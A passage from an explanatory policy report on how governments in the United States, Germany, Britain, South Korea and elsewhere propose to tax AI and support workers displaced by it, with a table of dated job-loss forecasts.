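| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Health care, guaranteed jobs and education | Data centres, on their energy use, and wealthy people | Newspaper-style essay in *Time*, May 2026 |

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed the most detailed of the cash taxes. It would charge a company either 2 percent of the value of the tokens it sells or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that AI models process. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5 percent. A company that runs a freely downloadable model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut labour costs.

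The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modelled on the agency that Franklin Roosevelt created during the Depression. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, unions, charities and others to hire people to build housing and infrastructure and to care for children and the elderly. Displaced workers would earn a wage in these jobs but get no payment if they didn't work. This fits the survey in which Americans preferred a guaranteed public job to a universal payment, although a 52-year-old office worker might not be able to do construction work or want to retrain as a carer.

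The starting rates are low for such an ambitious programme. If the companies covered by the tax sold $100 billion of AI services a year, a 3 percent rate would raise $3 billion, enough to pay 50,000 people $60,000 each. In Dynan and colleagues' milder scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Serena Booth, who argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job loss prove wrong. That is only partly true, because the tax falls on sales. Companies could sell a great deal of AI as a tool for people who keep their jobs, and the government would then collect the tax without needing the jobs programme.

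Casar also wants the tax to save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage of replacing people with machines. At the starting rate of 3 percent, it would offset very little. An employer pays about $4,600 a year in payroll taxes on a $60,000 salary. If $10,000 of AI services did the same work, the tax would be $300.

Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, planned a tax whose rate would rise with a company's AI revenue and which the company could not deduct from its taxable profit. In Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), his office described a second bill that would trigger an automatic response when unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. That threshold is much lower than the 10 percent in Anthropic's second tier, and the 6.3 percent unemployment in Dynan and colleagues' harsher scenario would trigger the response. However, the response would only require regulators, grant programmes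 and lenders to put employment first in their decisions, and would not itself pay anyone.

Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has the proposal closest to wage insurance. An aide described it to Roll Call (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026) as a wage-security programme for employees whose companies cut their jobs because of AI. Workers would presumably have to show that AI caused their job loss. The October bill from Senate Democrats to lengthen unemployment benefits would not require this.

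### Where the parties overlap

Republicans and Democrats have worked together mostly on studying AI's effects on jobs and training workers for them. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs in the year to mid-March 2026. One, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors and would improve tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would help workers whose employers want to keep them by letting companies reclaim 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

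Another bipartisan bill would set up a commission on AI and the economy, which would send Congress its first report within seven months, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. One of its Senate sponsors is Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who opposes taxing AI because he thinks the tax would slow development and push it towards China. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad". Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, said in June that the worst predictions about jobs had not come true. He would wait, and he favours reforms that would make sense with or without AI.

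### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Any bill described here that has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The reintroduced bills will have a much better chance of a hearing. Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is in line to chair it. That committee writes tax law and received Sanders's bill.

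Passing a law will still be hard. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, although tax and spending measures can sometimes pass with a simple majority. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. He has shown no interest in taking half of the AI companies or in Casar's jobs agency. A narrower law that lets the government accept shares donated by companies and pay the dividends to households could attract both sides. Trump has said he likes this idea, though Sanders considers it too little.

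## What have the German and British governments said?

Early in 2026, Germany's digital minister and Britain's investment minister each said that a basic income might help people who lose work to AI. Neither gave an amount or a date. The German debate has since moved to a tax on AI, which divides the cabinet, and the minister who first called for the tax has backed away from it. Benefits running out is also a less severe problem in these two countries than in the United States, because people without work or savings can claim means-tested support for as long as they qualify.

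### Wildberger keeps the idea and drops the name

In March 2026 Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said an unconditional basic income could become part of the answer to the upheaval AI brings to the labour market. He belongs to the CDU, the centre-right party of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, which governs with the centre-left SPD. Before becoming minister in May 2025, he ran the company behind the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn.

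In an interview published on 13 October, Wildberger told the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* that the term "basic income" was loaded and that he would not use it again, but would still look closely at the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He had reason to be wary of the name, since voters in Hamburg had rejected even a trial of basic income by more than three to two a year earlier.

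Wildberger expects AI to create more employment in the long run, though in different jobs from today's. He said companies growing with AI were currently adding staff, but he would not promise that this would continue. He did not say who would be paid under the concept he wanted to examine, or how much.

He was more definite about raising money. "We have to tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he said. He wanted to spend the proceeds on rebuilding the labour market by retraining people for work in fields such as the skilled trades and care (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*). News coverage conflated the tax with a basic income, but the tax he described would not pay for one.

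Wildberger backed away from the call for a tax in less than a day. He told the broadcasters RTL and ntv that he wanted growth through AI and was "not talking about new taxes", though he did not rule one out for later. He told an employers' conference that Germany already had enough taxes. He never gave a rate, a definition of AI revenue or a starting date. In late November he described the tax as a long-term option and said that AI must first come into use, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

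### What Merz said on 2 November

At the government's Digital Summit, a journalist asked Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs. The CDU's official answer is no. Merz instead said he had "always been somewhat reserved" about the idea in recent years and saw its many drawbacks, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). But he added that AI would change the world of work so fundamentally that Germans would have to "think about many of these aspects in the coming years". He mentioned productivity and what would happen to jobs that machines might soon do.

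The newspaper's headline presented this as a hint of sympathy for a basic income. That is a generous reading, since Merz named the drawbacks and no advantages, and "many of these aspects" covers more than cash payments. His remark does not commit the government to any policy. *Merz* (Kerl, 2026), published on the CDU's own website, describes the chancellor's central message at the summit as the need for AI to follow human values.

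His other plans for social spending point towards cuts. In May he defended reforms to health, care and pension insurance before a trade union congress that booed him. He warned that without the reforms, social contributions would reach nearly 50 percent of pay (Fiedler, 2026, *„Demografie und Mathematik“*).

### Why Germany is arguing about a tax

Those contributions explain why the tax question has drawn more attention in Berlin than the payment. Employers and employees together pay about 42 percent of gross wages into social insurance, split roughly in half. On a salary of €60,000 that comes to about €25,000 a year, nearly three times the payroll taxes on a similar American job. Employers pay no such contributions on software. If Germany's total wage bill fell by a tenth while spending on pensions and care stayed the same, the rate would have to rise from 42 to almost 47 percent, even without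 the added cost of an ageing population. The higher rate would make the remaining workers more expensive and give firms another reason to automate.

In a September paper, the SPD's members of parliament said they want everyone in work, and further sources of income and value added, to contribute more to the welfare state over time. They did not choose an instrument or a rate. The liberal FDP, which lost all its seats in parliament in 2025, accused the SPD of misjudging the country's "dramatic situation", according to *FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026).

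Karin Prien, the family minister and a deputy leader of Merz's own party, the CDU, told the magazine *Stern* in late October that if companies create value mainly through AI, the state must tax it. The coalition had no concrete plans at that point, according to SecurityDog (2026) in *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins*. Three weeks later, Jirmann and Hauser (2026), in *Debatte*, reported only that the finance minister wanted the proposals examined.

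| Who | Position on taxing AI, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Friedrich Merz, chancellor (CDU) | Against, so far |
| Katherina Reiche, economy minister (CDU) | Bring AI into use before taxing it |
| Karsten Wildberger, digital minister (CDU) | For a tax on 13 October, then only as a long-term option |
| Karin Prien, family minister (CDU) | For |
| Lars Klingbeil, finance minister (SPD) | Wants the proposals examined |
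| SPD members of parliament | For fair taxation of AI profits, with no detailed plan |

### The case against taxing AI revenue

Cornelißen's main practical objection is that AI revenue would be hard to define, a problem shared by taxes on automated labour. Within a few years almost every program will contain a model, and suppliers would dispute how much of the price counts as AI revenue. The tax would also fall on Mistral and Black Forest Labs, European AI developers that Wildberger praised in the same interview.

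The tax would also miss its target because, like Casar's tax in the United States, it would apply to software that helps staff as well as software that replaces them. The experts consulted in Kipper (2026), *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, similarly objected that the tax would not address the cause of the welfare state's troubles. They also expected it to endanger mid-sized firms and make Germany less competitive.

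A revenue tax would affect mid-sized firms because a supplier owes it whether or not it makes a profit. A 5 percent tax would take the whole profit of a supplier that keeps €5 of every €100 in sales. The supplier would therefore raise its prices, and its customers would bear much of the cost. A business press release makes this complaint in its title, *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026), or "AI tax would make progress and productivity more expensive."

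Wildberger said that companies whose growth and value arise in Germany must pay tax there, and taxing their sales would partly answer the objection, because sales are much harder to move abroad than profits. Britain has done this since 2020 with a 2 percent tax on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, which raises roughly £800 million a year. It has kept the tax, though President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that have one. A German tax on AI would face the same threat, since the largest suppliers are American.

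In an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, the economist Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania argued that taxing the businesses that gain from AI would slow its spread, which she does not see as a drawback because workers would have more time to find other jobs. That helps less in an economy that depends on exports, because foreign competitors would not pay the tax. She also fears that once the winners are known, they will ask why they should pay for other people's problems, a concern that applies directly to the "growth first" position of Wildberger and Reiche. Waiting makes the tax easier to design, but it also gives the companies that would pay it time to grow richer and better at resisting it.

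The economist Marcel Fratzscher, who heads the German Institute for Economic Research, wants more state control over AI and warned of a "threat to our existence", according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026).

### Alternatives from the tax's critics

Julia Jirmann of Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, the Tax Justice Network's German counterpart, opposes an AI tax from the left. She prefers international rules against profit shifting, a tax on excess profits and a tax on billionaires. Her opponent in the debate, the journalist Max Hauser, supports an AI tax if it means a tax on automation.

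Cornelißen has outlined a possible version of such a tax. Companies would contribute according to their value added, meaning wages plus profits, so a firm with high profits and few staff would pay more than it does now. For example, two insurers might each produce €10 million of value added, but one pays €9 million in wages while the other has automated and pays only €2 million. With employer contributions of 21 percent of wages, the first owes €1.89 million and the second €420,000. A flat levy of 11.55 percent on value added would raise the same total, and each would owe about €1.16 million. Cornelißen would also charge a higher rate to firms whose profits are large relative to their wage bill.

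The levy would exempt small firms, with size measured by turnover or value added instead of headcount. Otherwise, a law firm could escape the levy by automating work and cutting its staff from 60 to 20. The levy would also depend on how a company operates now instead of how many people it has recently dismissed. A charge on dismissals would shrink as the smaller workforce became normal, and a start-up that never hired many people would never pay it.

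Cornelißen concedes that profits are easier to shift than salaries, and proposes averaging profits over several years and measuring them across a whole corporate group. He also accepts that large companies would pay for job losses at small, exempt ones. A chemical plant full of expensive equipment would pay more even if it had never replaced anyone with AI. German politicians have argued over such a "machine tax" since the late 1970s but never introduced one. Italy has had a regional tax on companies' value added since 1998, with a standard rate of 3.9 percent, so the idea is at least workable.

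### Britain: one minister's remark

Jason Stockwood, a technology investor who joined the House of Lords in September 2025 and became investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in late January 2026 that the government would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". He suggested "some sort of UBI, some sort of lifelong learning mechanism" so that people could retrain. He had earlier raised the idea of taxing technology companies to pay for a basic income. He worried that AI would make a small group of very rich people even richer, because they control the capital and the technology.

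Rogelberg wrote that the government was weighing a basic income, and the article's headline said Stockwood was calling for one, but his own words were less definite. UBI was not government policy at the time, and Stockwood had no authority over benefits, which are the responsibility of the Department for Work and Pensions. In the same week Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced that a free scheme to train workers in AI skills would aim to reach 10 million of them by 2030. Her department's scheme offered the retraining Stockwood had suggested, but not the income.

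In a parliamentary debate in September 2016, the British employment minister, Damian Hinds, rejected a basic income, largely because of its cost. On 18 March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the House of Commons that he would consider the idea. Two days later his government instead chose to pay 80 percent of the wages of staff whom employers kept on without work, up to £2,500 a month, and to raise the main means-tested benefit by £20 a week.

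Britain's furlough scheme paid far more per person than any basic income under discussion, but it suited a shock that people expected to end. Germany has a similar programme, *Kurzarbeit*, which replaces part of the pay workers lose when their employer cuts their hours. Neither does much for workers who lose their jobs permanently, such as claims handlers.

### What would a universal payment add?

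The hypothetical 52-year-old would fare very differently in Germany and Britain. The table uses 2026 benefit rates and is for a single worker whose salary is comparable to the American's $60,000.

| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Old salary | €60,000 | £45,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | About €1,900 a month for 15 months | About £414 a month for six months |
| Means-tested support after that | €563 a month, plus reasonable rent and heating | £425 a month, plus help with rent |

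German unemployment insurance replaces 60 percent of take-home pay for someone without children, and lasts longer for older workers. The British benefit is a flat sum, about 11 percent of this worker's old salary. A British worker therefore has more to gain from any new payment in the first year.

Once unemployment insurance runs out, a universal payment set at the means-tested rate would add nothing for the poorest people in either country, because they already receive that much. If it also replaced help with rent, they would lose a lot. The people who would gain are those the means test excludes. In Britain, anyone with more than £16,000 in savings gets nothing from Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit. A 52-year-old with £20,000 in savings would have to spend £4,000 before claiming. Someone whose partner earns a decent wage may never qualify.

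A universal payment would also continue when the worker found a job. Universal Credit falls by 55 pence for each pound of take-home pay, above an allowance that some claimants get, so a low-paid job leaves the worker only a little better off. If nobody had to apply, a universal payment would reach people who are entitled to support but never claim it.

These gains are expensive when everyone gets the money. Paying £425 a month to about 43 million working-age adults in Britain would cost about £220 billion a year, or two-thirds of what income tax raises. Paying €563 a month to about 52 million in Germany would cost about €350 billion a year, or two-thirds of the federal budget. Savings on existing benefits and higher taxes on people in work would recover part of that, but Wildberger's tax would not come close to covering the rest. At 5 percent, it would raise €350 billion only if AI sales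 in Germany reached €7 trillion a year, more than the country's GDP.

Loosening the means test would be far cheaper. Britain's £16,000 savings limit has not changed since 2006 and would now be above £25,000 if it had kept pace with prices. Raising it would help displaced middle-aged workers, who are more likely than young ones to have savings, without requiring the state to pay people who still have jobs.

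A looser means test would still leave one large difference, because both countries expect claimants to look for work and cut their benefits if they don't. That is easy to defend in a temporary shock. But if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour, officials would be punishing people for failing to find jobs that no longer existed. Germany's labour ministry, led by Bärbel Bas of the SPD, would have to run any payment that lacked these conditions, but it drafted the 2026 reform of basic support for jobseekers, which brings faster and deeper cuts for people who miss appointments or refuse work.

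## Which other governments have linked payments to AI?

South Korea has gone further than Germany or Britain in linking AI to payments for citizens. President Lee Jae-myung has said that a basic income could share out the profits of the AI boom, and on 2 December 2026 parliament set up a fund for extra tax revenue from the country's chipmakers. Parliament has not approved any payment to citizens from that money. The Marshall Islands and Ireland already pay people without conditions, but for reasons unrelated to AI. China, India, Kenya and the Philippines have responded to the threat to jobs mainly with training.

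### Korea's chip windfall

Koreans are arguing mostly about the money AI already brings in, and less about possible wage losses. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make the memory chips that AI data centres need, and their profits have soared. The government expects the two companies to pay about 125 trillion won ($82 billion) in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion won more than in 2025, according to *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026). Korea can collect this money through its existing corporate tax, whereas Germany would need a new tax to raise much from AI.

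An extra 100 trillion won, split among about 52 million people, would give each roughly 160,000 won ($120) a month, a fifth of what the state guarantees a single person with no other income. The money may also not last. When chip prices slumped in 2023, Samsung made an operating loss at home and owed no corporate tax for the year.

### What President Lee has said

Lee supported basic income long before the chip boom. In his unsuccessful 2022 presidential campaign, he promised every Korean a basic income that would gradually rise to 1 million won a year. In March 2025, as opposition leader, he imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia with 30 percent of its shares owned by the public (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*). Later that month he told the historian Yuval Harari that people had branded him a communist for the idea.

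He has been more careful since taking office in June 2025. At a press conference on 8 June 2026, he said "companies will flee Korea" if only Korea made them share their profits with the public, according to *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains* (Yi, 2026). He wanted an international discussion instead. He treated the extra tax revenue as a separate matter, and said he would rather invest it in future growth than hurry to repay the national debt.

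Two days later *The Economist* published an interview in which Lee said that using part of companies' excess profits to fund a form of basic income, and so support consumer spending, could be "one of the very useful policy options". His office quickly added that he did not mean any specific company and was describing a challenge that the country "may one day need" to face, as quoted in Herald Business' *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'*. Lee has endorsed the idea of an AI-financed basic income but has not proposed one.

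### From a "national dividend" to a "K-Bonus"

Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, had started the argument a month earlier with a Facebook post calling for a "national dividend". He argued that part of the gains from the boom should go back to all Koreans because they had built the industrial base behind it together over half a century. He expected the gains to go mostly to shareholders, key engineers and people who own property around Seoul. He left open how to pay the dividend, but his examples included start-up money for young people, larger pensions, education accounts and a rural basic income, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026).

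Korean share prices fell 2.29 percent as investors took in the idea. The president's office called the post a personal opinion unrelated to any internal review. Lee then wrote that Kim had been talking about extra tax revenue, and dismissed as fake news the reports that Kim wanted to hand out company profits, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). In late June the prime minister, Kim Min-seok, told a World Economic Forum meeting in China that the government was considering combining AI wealth with basic income. He said Korea had a responsibility to test this and share the results, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026).

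The fund that emerged in August had a different purpose. It takes tax revenue above a benchmark based on average growth over the past decade, and saves some of it for years when revenue is weak. Its uses include investing in AI and helping young people with jobs, housing and starting a family, according to Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026). Lee had warned that AI could further damage young workers' prospects, so the fund has some connection to displacement. But it supports particular programmes, and nobody can claim a regular income from it.

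Parliament approved the fund as part of the 2027 budget. The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the windfall to repay government debt, and the compromise allows surplus money to be used to redeem bonds. It also lets ministers change only 20 percent of the fund's spending without parliament's approval, down from 30 percent, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

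That 20 percent soon became the basis for another proposal. Kim Min-seok, who now leads the ruling Democratic Party, called for a "K-Bonus" paid from excess tax revenue. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that some analysts calculated that a fifth of the fund's planned spending of 38.97 trillion won would pay about 150,000 won ($114) per person. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute objected that ministers can use the 20 percent rule only to adjust existing programmes. A bonus would need a supplementary budget, and therefore another vote in parliament.

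The party justifies the bonus by citing weak shop sales and a 2.1 percent fall in household incomes after inflation in the third quarter, rather than jobs lost to AI. A 52-year-old Korean who loses a well-paid office job after ten years of contributions can claim about 68,000 won a day in unemployment benefits for up to nine months, so the bonus would be worth a little over two days of benefits. Lee's government had already given nearly everyone at least 150,000 won in vouchers in July 2025 to revive spending. The bonus has only been suggested so far, although the fund is already law.

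### Objections at home

*Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue* reports the conservative politician Han Dong-hoon's complaint that nobody can say where normal profit ends and excess profit begins. Other critics point out that oil refiners have also had windfalls, which nobody called public property. Using tax revenue avoids most of this difficulty, because the chipmakers pay the same rates as other large companies and the excess is measured against the benchmark. But the benchmark covers all tax revenue, so a property boom could fill the fund as well as AI could.

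A People Power Party spokesman called the K-Bonus "a bill sent to future generations." He has a point, since the 2027 budget still relies partly on borrowing, and the money for the bonus could reduce the debt instead. He also warned about inflation, after the central bank had raised its interest rate to 3.25 percent. That warning is less persuasive for a single payment of 7.8 trillion won, about 0.3 percent of the country's annual output, than it would be for a monthly payment.

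Unions and the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, would rather share the gains through wages. He suggested "social solidarity wages", modelled on Nordic practice, to narrow the pay gap between chipmakers and smaller firms. Samsung's memory-chip staff expect bonuses of up to 600 million won each this year, while workers at its suppliers earn far less. Employers reject the idea, and Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, says current law does not let a third party set pay this way. Higher wages at suppliers would also not help people without jobs.

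### The rural basic income

Korea does have one national "basic income" program, which covers selected rural counties. Each resident gets 150,000 won a month, whatever they earn, in vouchers they can spend only locally. Existing residents qualify after 30 days and newcomers after 90, a rule meant to stop people from registering an address just to collect the money.

The agriculture ministry chose the first seven counties in October 2025 and soon added three more. Payments began in February 2026 in these ten, which include Yeoncheon near the North Korean border and Namhae on the south coast. Seven more joined in June, and 19 will join in 2027, for a total of 36. Some will add their own money. Goesan will pay 200,000 won, including 50,000 from the county, according to 소 (2026), in *영동·괴산·단양군민 농어촌 기본소득 받는다*.

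The ministry's stated aims are to counter rural depopulation and ageing, revive local businesses and compensate residents for their public contributions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rural Residents to Receive 150,000 Won Monthly as Seven Counties Selected*. Lee gave similar reasons when he visited two of the counties in October 2026 and promised to expand the scheme. AI is not among the official reasons, but it indirectly helps to fund the scheme. In Money Today's *Rural Basic Income Budget Increases from 304.7 Billion Won to 1.1658 Trillion* (2026), the agriculture minister refers to higher revenue from a special rural tax. Part of that tax falls on share sales, which have boomed along with the chipmakers.

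The main objections are about evidence and cost. *농촌 기본소득 1.2조 확대에 재정부담 우려* ("Worries over the cost of a 1.2 trillion won expansion of rural basic income"), by 김 (2026), reported a warning that expanding the pilot before its evaluation ends would make its effects harder to measure. With 36 of the 69 shrinking counties in the scheme, only 33 would remain for comparison. Local governments' total costs would more than double, even though the national government plans to raise its share from 40 to 50 percent.

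The Korea Rural Economic Institute estimates that extending the scheme nationwide would cost about 5 trillion won a year (Kim, 2026, *'Move your address, get $98 a month?'*). At 1.8 million won per person a year, that would cover roughly 2.8 million people, or one Korean in 19. Paying everyone in the country the same amount would cost about 93 trillion won, nearly all of the extra tax that the two chipmakers are expected to pay.

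### Free AI for every Korean

Korea is closer to providing free AI services than AI-linked payments. In July 2026 the science ministry set out "AI for Everyone", a plan to give all citizens free access to essential AI services, built mostly on Korean models. It planned to launch a general chatbot by the end of the year, along with software agents that help people apply for public services, and to add personal assistants from 2027. Participating companies get government computing capacity and must keep the essential functions free after it runs out, but they can charge for premium features.

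Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief, calls access to AI a basic right. "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce," he wrote, as quoted in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026). His proposal resembles OpenAI's "Right to AI", which also gives people nothing they can sell, but his has a ministry and a timetable behind it.

### The Marshall Islands and Ireland

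Advocates of basic income often cite two governments that pay people without asking them to look for work, but neither government gives AI as a reason for the payments.

| | Marshall Islands | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Every citizen living in the country | 2,000 artists and other arts workers |
| Amount | About $200 every three months | €325 a week |
| First payments | November 2025 | 2022 |
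| Source of the money | A trust fund built up with American money | General taxes |
| Official reason | The cost of living, and people leaving the islands | Low and unstable earnings in the arts, made worse by the pandemic |

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 42,000 people, has the closest thing to a national UBI, though the $800 a year it pays is far too little to live on. Its trust fund holds more than $1.3 billion, or about $31,000 per resident. To match that amount per resident, the United States would need a fund of about $10.5 trillion, 1.5 times the size of the one Sanders proposes. The islands' fund exists because of an agreement with the United States, which tested nuclear weapons there, and is not financed by taxes on technology.

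Ireland's payment is much larger, almost €17,000 a year, but it is a guaranteed income, not a UBI. An official taskforce on the recovery of the arts recommended it in 2020. The government chose recipients by lottery in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and announced in October 2025 that it would make the scheme permanent. The scheme costs about €34 million a year. Illustrators and composers may well lose work to AI, and the payment would help those who receive it, but the government's stated reason for the scheme is that artists' pay is irregular.

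### China: keep people in work

China's leaders treat AI as an employment problem and prefer to solve it with jobs and training. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan called for more training in AI skills, assessments of the risk to jobs, and a shift of innovation funding towards uses that create work. In January 2026 the human resources ministry said it would issue another document on supporting employment as AI spreads.

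President Xi Jinping argued against generous cash support in a 2021 speech on inequality, published in the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi*. He warned against falling into a trap of "welfarism" that rewards laziness. But since 2025 the government has paid parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, to try to raise the birth rate.

Chinese labour law puts much of the cost of displacement on employers. In December 2025 the Beijing labour authorities publicised the case of a map-data worker whose company had switched to AI and dismissed him. The company argued that its circumstances had changed fundamentally, which can be a lawful ground for dismissal. Arbitrators disagreed, because adopting AI was the company's own choice. They said the company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or find him another post.

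An employee with 15 years' service is generally owed about 15 months' pay if dismissed lawfully and 30 if dismissed unlawfully, with a cap for high earners. This severance pay could help a 52-year-old office worker more than most of the American proposals would. Graduates who can't find a job get nothing, and the many delivery riders and other workers without a formal employment contract get little. The requirement also gives companies a reason to hire fewer permanent staff.

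### Countries that could lose the work but not gain the tax

Call centres and other outsourced office work employ millions of people in lower-income countries. According to an article summarised by Mureithi (2026) in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, Kenya, India and the Philippines are among the exposed countries, and many such countries lack comprehensive social protection. None of the three governments appears to have proposed a payment for people who lose work to AI.

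India's finance ministry came closest to discussing payments linked to AI, but it argued against funding them with a tax on automation. In its annual economic survey in January 2025, the ministry said that if companies introduced AI carelessly, the pressure to compensate workers would be hard to resist. The state might then have to tax the profits from replacing labour, which the ministry thought would leave everyone worse off. Its 2017 survey examined a basic income of 7,620 rupees a year, but as a remedy for poverty and wasteful welfare schemes. In October 2025 the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, estimated that India's technology services workforce could shrink from at least 7.5 million to 6 million by 2031 without action, and proposed a national programme to train people in AI.

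The Philippines and Kenya have also emphasised skills, in AI strategies published in July 2024 and March 2025 respectively. The Philippines has more at stake because its outsourcing industry employs almost 1.9 million people and brings in about $40 billion a year from abroad.

These governments would struggle to fund a payment by taxing AI companies. Suppose an American bank pays a Manila call centre $20 million a year for 1,000 agents, then replaces them with an AI system from a Californian company for $5 million a year. The Philippines loses the income tax on the agents' wages and the sales tax on what they spend. It has nothing to tax in the new transaction, which is between two American companies.

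The Philippines can tax AI used within the country through the 12 percent value-added tax it has charged on digital services from foreign suppliers since June 2025, but Filipino customers bear much of that cost. Tax treaties usually allow a country to tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or other fixed base there. Kenya taxes foreign digital companies that no treaty protects by assuming they make a 10 percent profit on their Kenyan sales and taxing that profit at 30 percent, which amounts to 3 percent of sales. If Kenyans bought $50 million of AI services a year, this tax would raise $1.5 million, or less than 3 cents per Kenyan.

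American pressure makes such taxes riskier. In April 2025 India dropped a 6 percent levy on foreign companies' online advertising sales while negotiating a trade deal with the United States. A 2021 international agreement would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals, but President Trump declared in January 2025 that it had no force in the United States. Even that agreement would have divided the profits according to where the customers are, which would not help a country whose workers have lost their foreign customers.

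India has one advantage in funding payments, because several of the largest outsourcing companies are Indian and it can tax their profits if they adopt AI and keep their contracts. In the Philippines, many outsourcing firms are foreign-owned and get years of tax relief, and withdrawing it would give them a reason to move. The Philippine government would then have to tax other Filipinos, many of whom earn less than call-centre staff, or get help from the countries where AI companies pay their taxes. None of the AI funds proposed in Washington would pay anyone abroad.

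## When do they expect the job losses, and what does the labour market show?

The mass unemployment that many of these proposals anticipate has not arrived. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) puts the American unemployment rate at 4.0 percent for November 2026. Most of the forecasts that give a date cannot be tested until 2030 or later. There are signs that AI has made it harder for young people to get a first office job, but layoff figures, which get most of the attention, are a poor way to detect this.

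### The forecasts and their dates

Several of the executives who want new forms of income support have dated their predictions of job losses, and organisations have made other predictions, some far milder. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes Anthropic's scenarios for three levels of disruption to American jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), written for the consultancy McKinsey, estimates how many Americans may have to change occupation. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) cites an estimate from Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

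| Who | Date of forecast | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | March 2021 | AI will "read legal documents and give medical advice" within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that | March 2026, March 2031, then no date |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in one to five years | May 2030 |
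| Elon Musk | November 2025 | Work will be optional in 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 |
| Vinod Khosla | March 2026 | AI could automate 80 percent of current jobs by 2030 | 2030 |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | A scenario in which one in five white-collar jobs goes within four years | September 2030 |
| McKinsey | September 2026 | About 11 million American workers may need to move to new jobs in the next decade | 2036 |
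| Andrea Nahles | November 2026 | AI could eliminate about 800,000 German jobs in 15 years, while a similar number may appear | 2041 |

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to test because it includes an unemployment rate. For the rate to reach 10 percent by May 2030, another 10 million Americans would have to become unemployed in three and a half years, or about 240,000 a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists put AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. That pace would have to rise more than twentyfold to match the forecast. The labour market is not yet on the path Amodei described, but a slow start doesn't refute him, because he expects the technology to improve very quickly.

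Amodei's other number is harder to check, since no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. His wording has also changed. In 2025, Axios reported his warning that AI could "wipe out" half of these jobs in one to five years. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of them, and a disrupted job may survive in a different form. He gave the same range eight months after the first forecast, which moved the deadline to January 2031. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic gives no figure and accepts that some displacement may be unavoidable, but writes that "we cannot say how much".

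Anthropic's September scenario covers white-collar jobs at every level, not only junior ones. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, so losing a fifth would mean 6.4 million lost jobs. If everyone who lost one stayed unemployed and kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4 percent to nearly 8. A broader definition of white-collar work would make the losses larger. Anthropic presented this scenario as one of three possibilities, so it would not be wrong if the jobs still existed in 2030.

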